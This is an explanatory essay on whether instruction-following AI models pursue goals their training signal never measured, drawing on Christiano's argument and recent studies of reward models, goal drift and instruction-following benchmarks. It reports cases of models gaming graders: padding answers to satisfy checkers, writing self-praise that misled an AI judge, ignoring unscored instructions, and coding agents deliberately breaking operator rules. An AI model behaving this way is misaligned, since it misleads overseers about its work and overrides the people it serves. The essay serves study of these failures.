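# Whether instruction-following AI models can pursue goals their training did not measure

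## Why training might favour goals that are easy to measure

An instruction-following AI model is a computer program, now usually a large language model, that tries to carry out requests made in ordinary words. Developers train its behaviour instead of writing it by hand. They start with a network of billions of adjustable numbers, have it produce outputs, and use an algorithm to adjust the numbers so that the outputs improve. The score or example that the algorithm works from is called the training signal. People then use the finished model for tasks that no one ever scored, such as planning a company's strategy for the next five years or deciding how to care for an elderly parent. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems might do harm and how to prevent it, disagree about whether a model can pursue goals like these or only something that resembles what its training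 measured.

Much of the dispute goes back to *What failure looks like* (2019), a forum essay in which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that machine learning will make goals with easily measured results much easier to pursue than other goals. Suppose you want Bob to vote for Alice. You can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work, or you can build a predictive model of Bob and search for actions that lead him to vote for her. But if you want to help Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice, which depends on whether she would help bring about the kind of society he wants, you won't get a quick result to learn from. Trial and error therefore won't work, and you have to understand what you are doing and why it should turn out well.

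The argument is that developers choose AI systems by trial and error. They generate huge numbers of candidate behaviours, then refine and release whichever ones perform well on a training objective. This process needs a score to tell better attempts from worse ones. Some goals are quick and cheap to score, while scoring others takes years, is very expensive, or depends on a judgement about which sensible people disagree. Improvements in automated reasoning would therefore help more with the goals that are quick and cheap to score.

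A goal is easy to measure when someone can check quickly, cheaply and reliably whether a system has achieved it, as with passing a suite of software tests. A goal is hard to measure when success can be judged only slowly, at great expense or through disputed judgement, as with giving sound strategic advice. As Christiano granted, people have always found it easier to pursue a number than what the number stands for. He argued that machine learning widens this gap because it lets people try far more strategies and search far larger spaces of possible actions.

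One of Christiano's examples contrasts reducing reported crimes with actually preventing crime. The number of reported crimes falls if patrols improve, but it also falls if officers discourage victims from coming forward or record a robbery as lost property. A search that selects only for a lower number would not favour better patrols over these other methods. Distinguishing them would require knowing how many crimes took place, a figure that no office has.

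In *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, Clarke (2020) describes a similar real case. US police departments use a system called CompStat to track crime figures and police activity, and the results affect officers' promotion and pay. By Clarke's account, reported crime in New York fell 80% in one year, while officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40%. These figures are rough, since Clarke took them from a podcast. Laurel Eckhouse of the University of Denver has studied this kind of management more formally, using a model of incentives in which monitoring by numbers leads even public-spirited officials to spend their time on work that does not serve the public. Manipulation is hard to measure, because if a department alters its statistics, researchers see only the altered ones. Eckhouse got around this because police can reclassify a rape report as "unfounded", meaning they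 have concluded that the crime did not occur, but cannot do this with other violent crimes. Finding such a workaround can take a lot of work even for a research project that needs only an estimate or two, and a learning algorithm needs a score for every attempt.

Using a measurable proxy for a goal does not always end badly. Clarke compared CompStat with the pressure on academics to publish, which distorts research somewhat but may still do more good than harm.

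Christiano's essay goes on to tell a much larger story, in which institutions hand more and more decisions to systems that optimise profits, complaint counts and approval figures, until those figures no longer reflect what people wanted and people can no longer change course. That story depends on many further assumptions about politics and economics, but the premise about measurement can be true even if the story is false.

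The forum user Grue_Slinky questioned this premise early on in *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* (2019), asking why anyone should single out ease of measurement when machine learning has other weaknesses, such as its need for large amounts of data. A country's GDP is easy to measure, but there are at most a few hundred yearly figures for it, far too few for a neural network to learn from. This is a good point, though I think it refines the argument more than it weakens it.

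Training needs many measurements that take little effort and give results quickly, so a number that is available only once a year is unsuitable, however accurate it is.

The same critique gives the example of George Dantzig, who invented a famous method for solving optimisation problems in the 1940s and used it to plan his own diet. The computer's first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. When Dantzig excluded vinegar, the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After a few more rounds, he gave up on the method and ate sensibly. People notice when a measured objective goes wrong, and they stop pursuing it. But problems with crime figures are harder to notice than problems with a menu, because the fault is in the numbers people would check to find it. Clarke restated the premise conditionally, saying that machine learning favours easy-to-measure goals unless someone finds a satisfactory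 technical way to make AI systems try to do what their operators intend.

### The stages of training

How far the premise holds for today's models depends on what their training scores, which changes from stage to stage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual order as a long first stage on general data, followed by shorter stages that prepare the model for use.

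In pretraining, the long first stage, the model works through an enormous body of text and at each point assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports training on more than 32 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and long documents. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the objective as maximising the sum of log P(next token | earlier tokens) over all the text. The model scores −0.69 at a given point if it gave the actual next token a probability of one half, and −4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. The text already contains the right answers, so checking the predictions takes almost no effort. The model learns a great deal about the world this way, but the score has nothing to do with anyone's goals, and nothing in it makes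 the model do as a user asks.

In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers collect pairs of an instruction and a good response, and the algorithm raises the probability of the response given the instruction. This scores the model on how closely it matches an existing answer. If the instruction asks how to save a failing restaurant, the score does not depend on what later happens to the restaurant.

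Reinforcement learning comes next. The model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader can be a program, a person, a learned model or another AI. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it is a learned model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes the standard procedure. People compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer, developers use the comparisons to train a reward model that gives any answer a score, and the language model then learns to write answers that score highly. In the usual formula, if one answer's score exceeds another's by *d*, the predicted chance that a person prefers it is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), so a one-point lead gives a chance of about 73%.

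In RLHF, people may not score the model's answers directly. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, took only the prompts from a set of human comparisons and used an existing reward model to produce all the rewards, with a deduction for answers that were too long. RLHF therefore measures a prediction of which answers people would like when they read them. This is closer to what the restaurant owner needs than similarity to a sample answer, but it still doesn't measure whether the restaurant survives.

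*Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR). It kept the RLHF objective but replaced the reward model's prediction with a function that checks the answer. For a mathematics problem, the function can compare the result with a known solution, and for code it can run tests.

Developers who have a choice tend to prefer checks that a program can run to learned reward models. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that every prompt in the training set had an unambiguous test of this kind, so training did not need a reward model, whose noise might have outweighed the signal. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes the same preference and the use of a learned reward model as the fallback for prompts that have no clear right answer. In practice, these developers are applying the distinction that Christiano draws.

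But developers do train models on hard-to-measure tasks, using other graders. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a reasoning model that compares each response with a fixed reference answer and estimates which would win, while responses with fabricated citations or overconfident claims get no reward. DeepSeek wrote rubrics, or lists of explicit criteria, and had the model being trained also act as the judge. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that rubrics extend reinforcement learning to open-ended work but make it depend heavily on the judge's quality. Softer graders of this general sort do seem to help. On open-ended benchmarks in *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), models that learned only from verifiers scored far below those that learned from a reward model, though another language model assigned those scores too.

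The 2019 argument therefore needs some adjustment, because hard-to-measure tasks can now be scored quickly and easily. But the score reflects how an answer looks to a judge at the time, and none of these methods measures whether the advice turned out to be good a year later.

### Built-in objectives and prompts

After training, a user steers the model with a prompt, which is the text the model receives in use. It may contain a question, documents, and standing instructions from the company that runs the service. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a model that responds to a request for a travel plan by drawing on what it has learned about geography, transport and food. They also describe AI agents, which are models with access to tools such as a web browser. Agents often take their goals from users in natural language. The deployment goal is whatever the model is asked to achieve in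 the prompt. The prompt does not change the network's numbers, and it need not come with a score.

Users of older, single-purpose systems cannot tell them what goal to pursue. Designers typically build a recommender, the software that picks the posts in a social-media feed, to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on what it shows. Clarke quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argued that such an algorithm learns to change its users, since people with more extreme views click more predictably. That claim is contestable. Either way, a user who wants to see things worth remembering in a month has no way to tell the recommender. To give it that goal, engineers would have to find a number that represents the goal and retrain the system.

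A user can type a request to a general model without anyone having to retrain it or score what the user remembers a month later. If the model then does what the user asked, the bias towards measurable goals might matter much less than Christiano feared. The researcher Richard Ngo made roughly this point in reply to him.

The model's ability to follow a written instruction also came from training. To switch on DeepSeek-V4's most thorough reasoning mode, the developers add an instruction to the prompt that demands maximum effort and forbids shortcuts. They had also run separate reinforcement learning for that mode, with its own length penalty. Some of the thoroughness presumably comes from the instruction and some from the rewards, and it is hard to tell from outside how much each contributes. For a goal that no reward ever covered, the model would have to act on the instruction alone, or else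 it would fall back on whatever its graders had taught it to produce.

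## The argument that a goal can be given in words after training

Some researchers expect the model to act on the instruction, whatever its graders scored in training. Their position, here called the decoupling claim, is that a general instruction-following model can pursue a deployment goal that its training signal never measured. If they are right, the restaurant owner can ask for a plan that will keep the restaurant open, and the model will work towards keeping it open. The claim has four premises.

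1. The competence that a model acquires in training is general, so it carries over to tasks nobody scored.
2. The goal arrives as text when someone uses the model.
3. The model grasps what the text means, vague terms included.
4. The text moves the model to act, so that its behaviour serves the goal it has understood.

Different kinds of evidence bear on each. If models are far better at passing tests than at giving strategic advice, their competence is less general than the argument needs. If a company generates a hundred answers and keeps the one with the highest score, or sets the model to raise a sales figure, then a measurement is again guiding the results, this time during use, and the goal is no longer given only as text. Experiments that set a user's wishes against a grader's, or an instruction against a trained habit, test whether the text actually guides the model's behavior. Comprehension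 is the least disputed of the four, and it is easy to mistake it for the last one.

The claim also has a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that no single metric has to be the model's goal, because the same network can seek profit for one user and lower emissions for another. The strong version is that the prompt alone determines what the model pursues, with no influence from training. The weak version is enough to distinguish a language model from a recommender that can only maximise clicks. But a model could take its goals from the prompt and still, in every task, favour the kind of result its graders rewarded during training, so only the strong version would fully answer Christiano's worry.

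### How the goal became an input

The idea of choosing a system's goal after training is older than language models. In ordinary reinforcement learning, one reward function defines one task, so an agent that has learned to reach the north door of a maze has to be retrained to reach the south door. In 1993 the computer scientist Leslie Kaelbling proposed making the goal one of the agent's inputs, so that a single agent could learn to reach many places and someone could pick the destination later. In the 2010s researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI applied this idea, now called goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, to neural networks, which could sometimes reach goals they had never practised. The goals were typically outcomes that a program could easily check, such as an object being at a certain position on a table.

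Language models widened the range of goals to anything a person can put into words. When OpenAI published GPT-3 in 2020, few-shot prompting drew the most attention. If a user typed three English sentences, each followed by its French translation, and then a fourth English sentence, the model would translate the fourth without any further training. GPT-3 had learned only to predict text, so users often had to write a request as the start of a document that the answer would continue. Fine-tuning on instructions later let people ask directly. *Generalization Analogies* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) points out that OpenAI's InstructGPT did well on requests in Spanish and requests about programming, although its fine-tuning data contained very few of either.

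### The case for the claim

In a 2021 reply to Christiano, Richard Ngo argued that the more general an AI system is, the easier it should be to train it to pursue a vague target. People need very few examples to do well at a new task, and they can follow even vague instructions. The systems in Christiano's story are capable enough to manipulate investors and hide the failures of law enforcement from the public. To do that against human opposition, a system would have to take account of many things that nobody measures. Ngo asked why a system that flexible could not also learn behaviour nuanced enough to be beneficial.

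Ngo later added a note saying he no longer fully endorsed this part of the essay. He had thought Christiano was worried only about narrow systems, each tuned to one metric, but Christiano replied that he hadn't meant to limit his concern to those. By the end of their exchange, Ngo was much more sympathetic to Christiano's argument. The retraction concerns his reading of Christiano, though. Ngo's best argument for decoupling came later in the same discussion and doesn't depend on that misreading.

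Ngo expected developers to train on tasks with quick feedback and rely on the learning to carry over to tasks that take years to judge. If they train a model only to reduce reported crime over short periods, its behaviour in training would be very weak evidence of what it will do over ten years, because reducing reports over ten minutes and reducing them over a decade are almost unrelated tasks. But if they train it to follow a wide range of instructions, the successful examples all involve the model doing as someone asked, and Ngo thought there would be enough examples for it to learn that concept reasonably well. The model would then approach a long task with a general motivation to follow instructions, which has no strong bias towards easily measured goals. Ngo added that the model reads an instruction on every task but need never see the rating, so it would more naturally learn to aim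 at following instructions than at getting high ratings. Christiano replied that the model could just as naturally learn from the same training to do whatever the instruction-giver would rate highly.

Ngo also distinguished measurements cheap enough to train on from those people can afford once a system is in use. A developer might spend a few cents scoring one training answer, while whole academic disciplines could spend years studying what an important system does in the world. A model that never trained on those expensive evaluations has had no practice at gaming them. Christiano expected a smaller gap between the two kinds of measurement, because developers would also look for training methods that do well on the expensive evaluations.

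The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make a bolder case for what they call language agents, programs that repeatedly call a language model and store the agent's goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences. In one simulated town, a resident named Sam Moore wakes up with the goal of running in a local election and spends the day persuading other residents to vote for him. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that such agents bypass the problem of specifying a reward, because their objective is a sentence rather than a mathematical function. They contrast this with an experiment in which researchers wanted an agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. The agent learned to flip the red brick over instead. One could ask a language agent to put one brick on the other, and a model like GPT-4 can recognize that turning a brick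 upside down doesn't count.

They make a similar point about means and ends. An agent learned to open chests with keys in a setting with many chests and few keys. It then kept collecting keys even when it had more than it could use. They argue that a language agent would know the extra keys were useless. They start with an estimate of about 10% for the chance that, if anyone builds artificial general intelligence, humanity loses control of it with catastrophic results. Based on arguments like these, they calculate that language agents could reduce that chance to 1.9% or even 0.05%, depending on how much credit one gives them.

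The agent's goal is written in words, but the language model that reads it and makes the plans was trained on a mathematical objective in the usual way. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini considered whether the model might plan for something other than the written goal. They answered that it has no incentive to mislead and nowhere to hide a plan, because nothing informs it that its outputs drive an agent and its weights don't change while the agent runs. The first of these reasons is now out of date, since today's agents typically run on prompts that describe the model's tools and its job.

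The goal agnosticism proposal attributes the flexibility to pretraining instead. The forum user porby (2023), in *FAQ: What the heck is goal agnosticism?*, applies the term to a system that has no unconditional preferences about the state of the outside world. The system only maps inputs to outputs, and for some inputs the output is what a goal-seeking character would write or do. Porby explicitly rejects the idea that such a system is an optimiser that can be given any goal.

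Pretraining would tend to confine preferences to the contexts where they improve prediction. For example, a network might learn to predict the moves of two players, one playing chess and the other antichess, where the object is to lose your pieces. If a preference for losing pieces affects the chess predictions, those predictions get worse and training reduces the effect. Each preference ends up tied to its own game. Pretraining data also includes the work of millions of writers, along with computer programs and data logs. A preference could survive across all of this data only if it suited all of it, and hardly any preference would.

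This is persuasive for pretraining, where every token gets its own score and training tends to penalize anything that doesn't help with prediction. As porby acknowledges, it is weaker when scores are sparse. A simulated walker that gets 100 points for crossing a line and nothing otherwise may flop along like a fish or exploit a bug in the software. Heavy reinforcement learning with a distant, sparse reward could therefore give a model goals that nobody knows about. In 2023 porby judged that the fine-tuning of models such as GPT-4 strayed only slightly from the ideal. Developers have since adopted RLVR, which often gives a single score to a whole chain of reasoning and so is closer to the walker's situation. The argument that a model has no goals of its own therefore works best for a pretrained model, which does not yet reliably do what users ask.

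Seth Herd, who writes about alignment, is interested in instruction-following for the more practical reason that developers will probably aim for it when they build much more advanced systems. They already train for it, it lets them keep control, and it spares them from settling what is good for humanity. Herd's ideal is a good employee who does what the boss means and checks first. If told to increase sales of one product, this employee wouldn't do it by taking customers from another of the company's products. Herd estimated that language models already understood what people mean more than 90% of the time.

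Herd later became more confident that developers would try to give models goals in words, and less confident that it would be easy. Part of the difficulty is that developers also train models to predict text, refuse harmful requests and solve hard problems, and any of these might override an instruction at an important moment. A defender who accepts this has given up the strong version of the claim that a goal can be given in words after training.

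### What the reward settles and what it leaves open

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action for each input. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) write it as π(a | x), where *a* is the action and *x* the input, and note that a goal-conditional agent's input includes its task. If we split the input into a situation *s* and an instruction *g*, the policy becomes π(a | s, g). For a language model, *a* is the text it writes or the tool it uses, *g* is the request, and *s* is the rest of the input.

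Let *D* be the set of instructions that graders scored in training, and let r(s, a, g) be the reward for doing *a* in situation *s* when the instruction was *g*. Leaving aside refinements such as length penalties, training looks for a policy that makes this quantity as large as possible:

J(π) = the average of r(s, a, g), over instructions *g* in *D*, the situations that come with them, and actions drawn from π(a | s, g)

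An instruction outside *D* might ask for a plan that will keep a restaurant open for ten years. J does not depend on how a policy responds to it. Two policies could behave identically on every instruction in *D*, yet one could give the restaurant owner the plan most likely to work and the other the plan that sounds most impressive. Both would get the same J, so we can't determine from the reward which one training will produce.

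The reward can still affect the restaurant plan, because a neural network uses the same parameters to respond to every instruction. An adjustment that improves the score on a coding problem can also change the advice about the restaurant, in a direction that J doesn't specify. Machine-learning researchers call this generalisation. It wouldn't happen if the policy were a table with a separate row for each instruction, because training would fill in only the rows in *D*. The model's response to an ungraded instruction depends on what it learned in pretraining, which instructions the graders scored, and the quirks of the learning algorithm.

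Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. The rewards fitted "go to the yellow thing" and "go to the diagonal line" equally well, but the agent tended to go to the gem. They say you could just tell a language agent whether you care about colour or shape. That seems right for colour and shape, but rewards can also fit both "do what the instruction asks" and "produce what a grader of this instruction would like". Explaining which of those you want is another instruction, and the model could pursue either goal in responding to it.

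*Instructions are all you need* (2025) describes training models to satisfy some kinds of constraint and then testing them on different kinds, including agent tasks and conversations with several turns. One model with 8 billion parameters gained 6.1 points on one of these tests and 7.3 on another. Its performance fell on certain general benchmarks, which the paper attributes to a trade-off between following instructions and reasoning. The gains are direct evidence that training on some instructions helps with others. But they come from benchmarks whose answers could be scored, so they don't show whether models can pursue goals that nobody can score.

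Clymer and colleagues got less encouraging results when they looked more closely at what models had learned. They trained reward models on one kind of instruction and tested them on another. A model trained to judge answers to Python programming requests picked the better answer to US history questions 84% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It could have done this by learning the general idea of following an instruction, or by learning to prefer answers that sound like ordinary internet text. They also built cases in which these two would favour different answers. In a simplified example, the prompt is to name an animal that barks without answering in capitals, but it also mentions that an answer in capitals would earn $100. Reward models often failed on cases like this. They seemed to have learned to favour the response that a person on the internet might plausibly give, which is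 usually also the one that follows the instruction.

These 2023 models had learned from fairly narrow sets of examples, and developers now use far more varied ones. Ngo could reasonably argue that the result would not hold for models trained that way. But the result still shows that a model can do very well on unfamiliar instructions without having learned the concept that Ngo's argument requires, and that ordinary tests may not reveal this.

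*Giving AIs safe motivations*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, centres on a similar gap. Developers can safely check whether an AI follows instructions only where a failure would be tolerable, but they need it to follow them where a failure would be disastrous. Carlsmith adds that developers may be unable to collect enough training examples of tasks that take many months to complete and evaluate, even if there is no danger in trying. He doesn't think that generalising beyond the tests is hopeless, since you can be very confident that your best friend wouldn't kill you even though your friend has never had a good opportunity. He also thinks it is an open question which flaws in a training signal lead to which kinds of bad behaviour elsewhere.

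### Understanding a goal and acting on it

Most of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's examples are about comprehension, such as knowing what stacking is or what keys are for. But a model could understand an instruction without acting on it, just as a patient can understand that the doctor recommends exercise and still not exercise. Testing whether a model acts on what it knows requires separating a lack of ability from a failure to use it.

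Everitt and colleagues devised a measure that does this. They define goal-directedness as

(actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of the model's abilities − random performance)

Suppose a model is asked to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. In this invented example, picking blocks at random gives 15 cm on average, the model would get 18 cm if it measured the blocks as well as it could, and its actual towers average 17 cm. Its goal-directedness is then (17 − 15)/(18 − 15), or about 0.67. A clumsy model that does its best would score 1, higher than a skilful model that doesn't use its full ability.

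In their experiments the blocks were between 5 and 10 cm tall, and a model could measure them any number of times. Each reading had a typical error of 10% of the block's height, so averaging several readings gave a better estimate. To estimate what a model could achieve by using its abilities fully, the researchers tested each skill separately, for instance by asking only for the height of one block. They then simulated how well the model would do on the whole task if it used its skills equally well there. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task.

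In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro had to build two towers of roughly equal height from five blocks. It measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take multiple measurements, and then went ahead without taking them. Two of its readings were 10.17 and 10.29 cm, a difference much smaller than the likely error. The tower it built was not the best one available, even though its remark clearly shows that it had identified what the goal required.

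Urging a model to "really go for it" improved its performance, but not to the level it was capable of. The best performers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, came close to full marks. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores don't show how diligent current models are. Everitt and colleagues suggest that developers may have caused the shortfall by fine-tuning the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which would conflict with measuring a block ten times. If so, an earlier reward for brevity was competing with the goal in the prompt.

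In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether words can set a model's goal. They had models run a simulated investment fund in which a stock could serve profit or the environment but never both. For 15 steps, the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, set the goal of maximising profit. The researchers then rewrote the prompt to set the goal of minimising emissions, without sending a message about the change, and ran ten more steps. Models from the GPT and Gemini 2.5 Flash families switched immediately. Claude Sonnet 4.5 generally switched if it reasoned before answering, but without reasoning first it kept pursuing profit, as did Qwen3-235B.

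For the models that switched, the same network pursued opposite goals depending on a few words in the prompt. This directly supports the weak version of the decoupling claim. However, both goals were measurable, and financial returns and emissions are familiar things to optimise.

Other runs in the same study suggest that a model can understand a goal and still fail to act on it fully. The researchers let a weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, run the fund and stray from its goal, then had a stronger model take over with the full record. The reasoning versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash typically appeared to identify the correct goal but had trouble pursuing it. In another variant, the goal was to change from emissions to profit partway through. After taking over, most of the models put new money into profitable stocks but kept the green stocks GPT-4o-mini had bought, although the prompt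 required them to use the whole budget, including existing holdings. Menon and colleagues score this as drift on a scale from 0 to 1. For a fully invested fund, the score is the share of money in the wrong stocks, so a fund with 30% left in green stocks would get 0.3.

Some of the drift may have been misunderstanding. GPT-5-mini drifted when the prompt didn't state explicitly that existing holdings counted, and kept to the goal when it did. Adherence has also been improving. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) used an earlier version of the simulation and found that every agent tested drifted when news and messages favoured a competing goal, though less so when the prompt strongly emphasised a single goal. Under similar pressure, and without an earlier example of drift to follow, all the newer models that Menon and colleagues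 tested kept to the goal for 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations.

This trend supports the premise that text moves models to act, but it is not enough to support the strong version of the claim if the remaining failures lean in a particular direction. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) found that they do. The study gave coding agents 12 programming tasks in a row, with an explicit rule to follow and comments in the code arguing against the rule. In one version, the rule required agents to write passwords directly into the code for convenience, while comments warned that this was unsafe. In the reverse version, the rule forbade it and the comments favoured convenience. If the agents were merely careless or easily swayed, you would expect similar numbers of violations in both.

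GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 broke the convenience rule more often as the tasks went on, but seldom broke the security rule. In another experiment, the rule was to save time by skipping a repeated security check. GPT-5 mini followed it at first but broke it in every run by the ninth task. Another model classified these violations as deliberate. By contrast, Grok Code Fast 1's clearest violations were of a privacy rule. Saebo and colleagues suggest this may reflect weaker safety training.

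The rules and comments were roughly mirror images, so the asymmetry presumably comes from the models' training. The evidence covers only three pairs of values, all related to safety, and the rules were somewhat contrived. But it is hard to reconcile with the view that the prompt alone determines how a model behaves.

A preference for secure code differs from the bias that Christiano predicted. Developers very likely wanted their models to care about security, and many users would be glad of it. His argument requires that training leave models with a tendency to produce work that scores well even when the user has asked for something else. Whether models have that tendency depends a great deal on how developers teach them to follow instructions and on who does the grading.

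## How models are trained and graded on following instructions

An instruction often contains several requirements, and the grader that scores a model's answers in training may be able to check only some of them. Suppose someone has until Friday to accept a job offer and asks a model for advice. The answer should be under 200 words, have three bullet points, mention the deadline, and help the person decide. A short program can count the words and bullet points and search for "Friday", but it can't measure whether the answer helps the person decide.

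Suppose the model writes two answers that are both short and mention Friday. The tidy answer has three bullet points, but its advice is empty. The useful answer would help a great deal, but it has only two bullet points. The program gives the tidy answer 3/3 and the useful answer 2/3.

Many developers train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the standard deviation. In this case the average is 5/6 and the standard deviation is 1/6, so the tidy answer gets +1 and the useful answer gets −1. Training then makes tidy, empty answers more likely. If the useful answer had included a third bullet point, both would have scored 3/3, and the quality of the advice would have made no difference. A different kind of grader might have ranked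 the useful answer higher.

### Demonstrations and human comparisons

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 released in 2022, set the pattern for training models to follow instructions. Contractors wrote example answers for the model to imitate, then compared answers the model had written. OpenAI used these comparisons for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) credits this work with popularising RLHF for language models.

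A person who writes an example answer reads the whole request, including the part about helping the reader decide. But fine-tuning rewards only a match with that person's words, so a demand in the request affects training only as far as those words reflect it. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in models trained to repair faulty computer programs. A model that learned only from human repairs made small changes, as people do, but struggled to get the programs working. The paper suggests that the size of a change is visible in an example, while its correctness is only implicit. Advice is probably similar, since a good example shows what helpful advice looks like but doesn't show much about why it worked for that reader.

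Someone who compares two finished answers can consider the whole of each, and might well prefer the useful answer despite its missing bullet point. However, that person gives one verdict on all four demands, and usually isn't the person with the job offer. According to He and colleagues, this method also needs a great many comparisons, and the reward model's scores are hard to interpret and easy to exploit.

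### Programs that check constraints

IFEval, a test that Google researchers published in 2023, uses a program instead of human judgement to check responses. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, describes it as 541 prompts with 25 types of constraint, such as using no commas or writing entirely in capitals. Using a program makes the scores easy to reproduce, but it checks only the constraints, not the rest of the request. Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) point out in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* that a model could write nonsense and still pass if it avoided commas and the letter "c". *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that IFEval scores can fall by up to 61.8% when someone rewords the prompts.

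By 2025 even some very small models scored above 80% on IFEval. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench, a test with 58 new types of constraint, to find out whether models had learned a general skill. One constraint requires the answer to contain two statements for every question. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, leading models at the time, scored below 50%. Pyatkin and colleagues concluded that most models had overfitted to the familiar constraints. They chose the new constraints to be challenging, so some of the gap must reflect difficulty. Still, the skill carried over poorly, even though a program could check the new constraints as easily as the old ones.

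Developers also use these checkers as graders in training. Pyatkin and colleagues did this with an 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3. Its IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 92.2 and its IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6. But its score fell from 33.5 to 21.3 on AlpacaEval, which uses an AI judge to compare answers to general requests. They also had GPT-4.1 rate how well the answers handled each request apart from its constraints, and it gave higher ratings to the answers from before this training.

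In one case, the prompt was a question about how far a flower shop should cut its prices to earn the most profit. The response also had to include certain words, highlight some passages and be at least 972 words long. The over-trained model kept repeating the required words in highlighted type and never addressed the question.

To counter this, Pyatkin and colleagues added a general reward model. If an answer met at least some of the constraints, it gained 1 point when the reward model rated it above a threshold and lost 0.5 otherwise. In the job-offer example, if the program's score is the fraction of constraints met, the tidy answer would get 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the useful answer would get 2/3 + 1, or about 1.67. This assumes the reward model rates the useful answer above the threshold and the tidy one below it. With the new reward, the Tülu model's AlpacaEval score was 31.6, close to its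 starting score, but its IFBench score was only 30.

In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) tracked this kind of decline during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on constraints published by Pyatkin and colleagues. After 180 training steps, the median answer had shrunk from 114 words to 28.5, and by then the model was getting full marks. By step 390 the median was 18 words, and some answers were just section headings with nothing under them.

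They then trained the same model on different tasks, which involved drafting documents from an outline. Most of the reward came from an AI judge that checked whether each section contained the required content. The model's answers did not shrink in this way. The table gives scores out of 100 after 180 steps.

| Test | Before training | Reward for program-checked constraints only | Reward that also covers content |
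|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| Goldstein and colleagues' own test | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

Each version improved most on the test that resembled its reward. AdvancedIF and ComplexBench resembled neither reward, and scores on them rose or fell by less than two points. The increase from 42.3 to 82.2 may overstate the second version's improvement, because the same judge scored the answers in training and in the test.

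Damani and colleagues ran a cleaner test of what happens when the prompt includes an instruction that the reward does not measure. In their program-repair task, the prompt told every model to correct the faulty code without rewriting everything from scratch. One model, rewarded only for passing tests, became much better at repairing programs but learned to rewrite them from scratch. The instruction was in the prompt throughout training, but ignoring it did not reduce the model's reward.

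The researchers added the missing requirement by training a second model to distinguish human repairs from the first model's. A repair that passed its tests then earned a reward equal to the second model's estimate of the probability that a person had written it. For example, a working repair judged 80% likely to be human would earn 0.8. Repairs that failed their tests earned nothing. The success rate rose from 50% to 65%, and the repairs stayed about as small as human ones.

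The study trained one small model on one task, whereas commercial developers train on a mix of many. The remedy also needs human examples that clearly show the missing quality. There are plenty of small repairs to learn from, but advice that had demonstrably improved people's decisions would be much harder to collect.

### Rubrics and AI judges

With a rubric, an AI judge can score whether a response meets demands that a program can't check. He and colleagues had experts write rubrics for the 1,645 conversations in their benchmark and for other conversations used in training. In one training example, a user wanted hiking suggestions for the Ozarks. The rubric's seven questions covered the number of hikes, the style of the headings, the length of the descriptions, whether the hikes ran from shortest to longest, whether each section ended with a time, how that time was written, and whether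 two earlier suggestions had been removed. None covered whether the times were accurate or the hikes were good. When choosing prompts for the benchmark, He and colleagues avoided ones that also tested factual accuracy.

Experts can't write a rubric for every training prompt, so He et al. trained one model to write rubrics and another to grade responses with them. They measured each model's agreement with human experts by F1, a score that penalizes both misses and false alarms and reaches 1 for a perfect match. The rubric writer scored 0.79, and the grader scored 0.73, up from 0.52 before it was trained for the task.

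With these graders, the share of AdvancedIF prompts on which Llama 4 Maverick met every criterion rose from 51.4% to 58.1%. In early runs, the model learned to add remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, which misled the judge. The researchers responded by adding a criterion against such self-praise and another against answers that broke off early.

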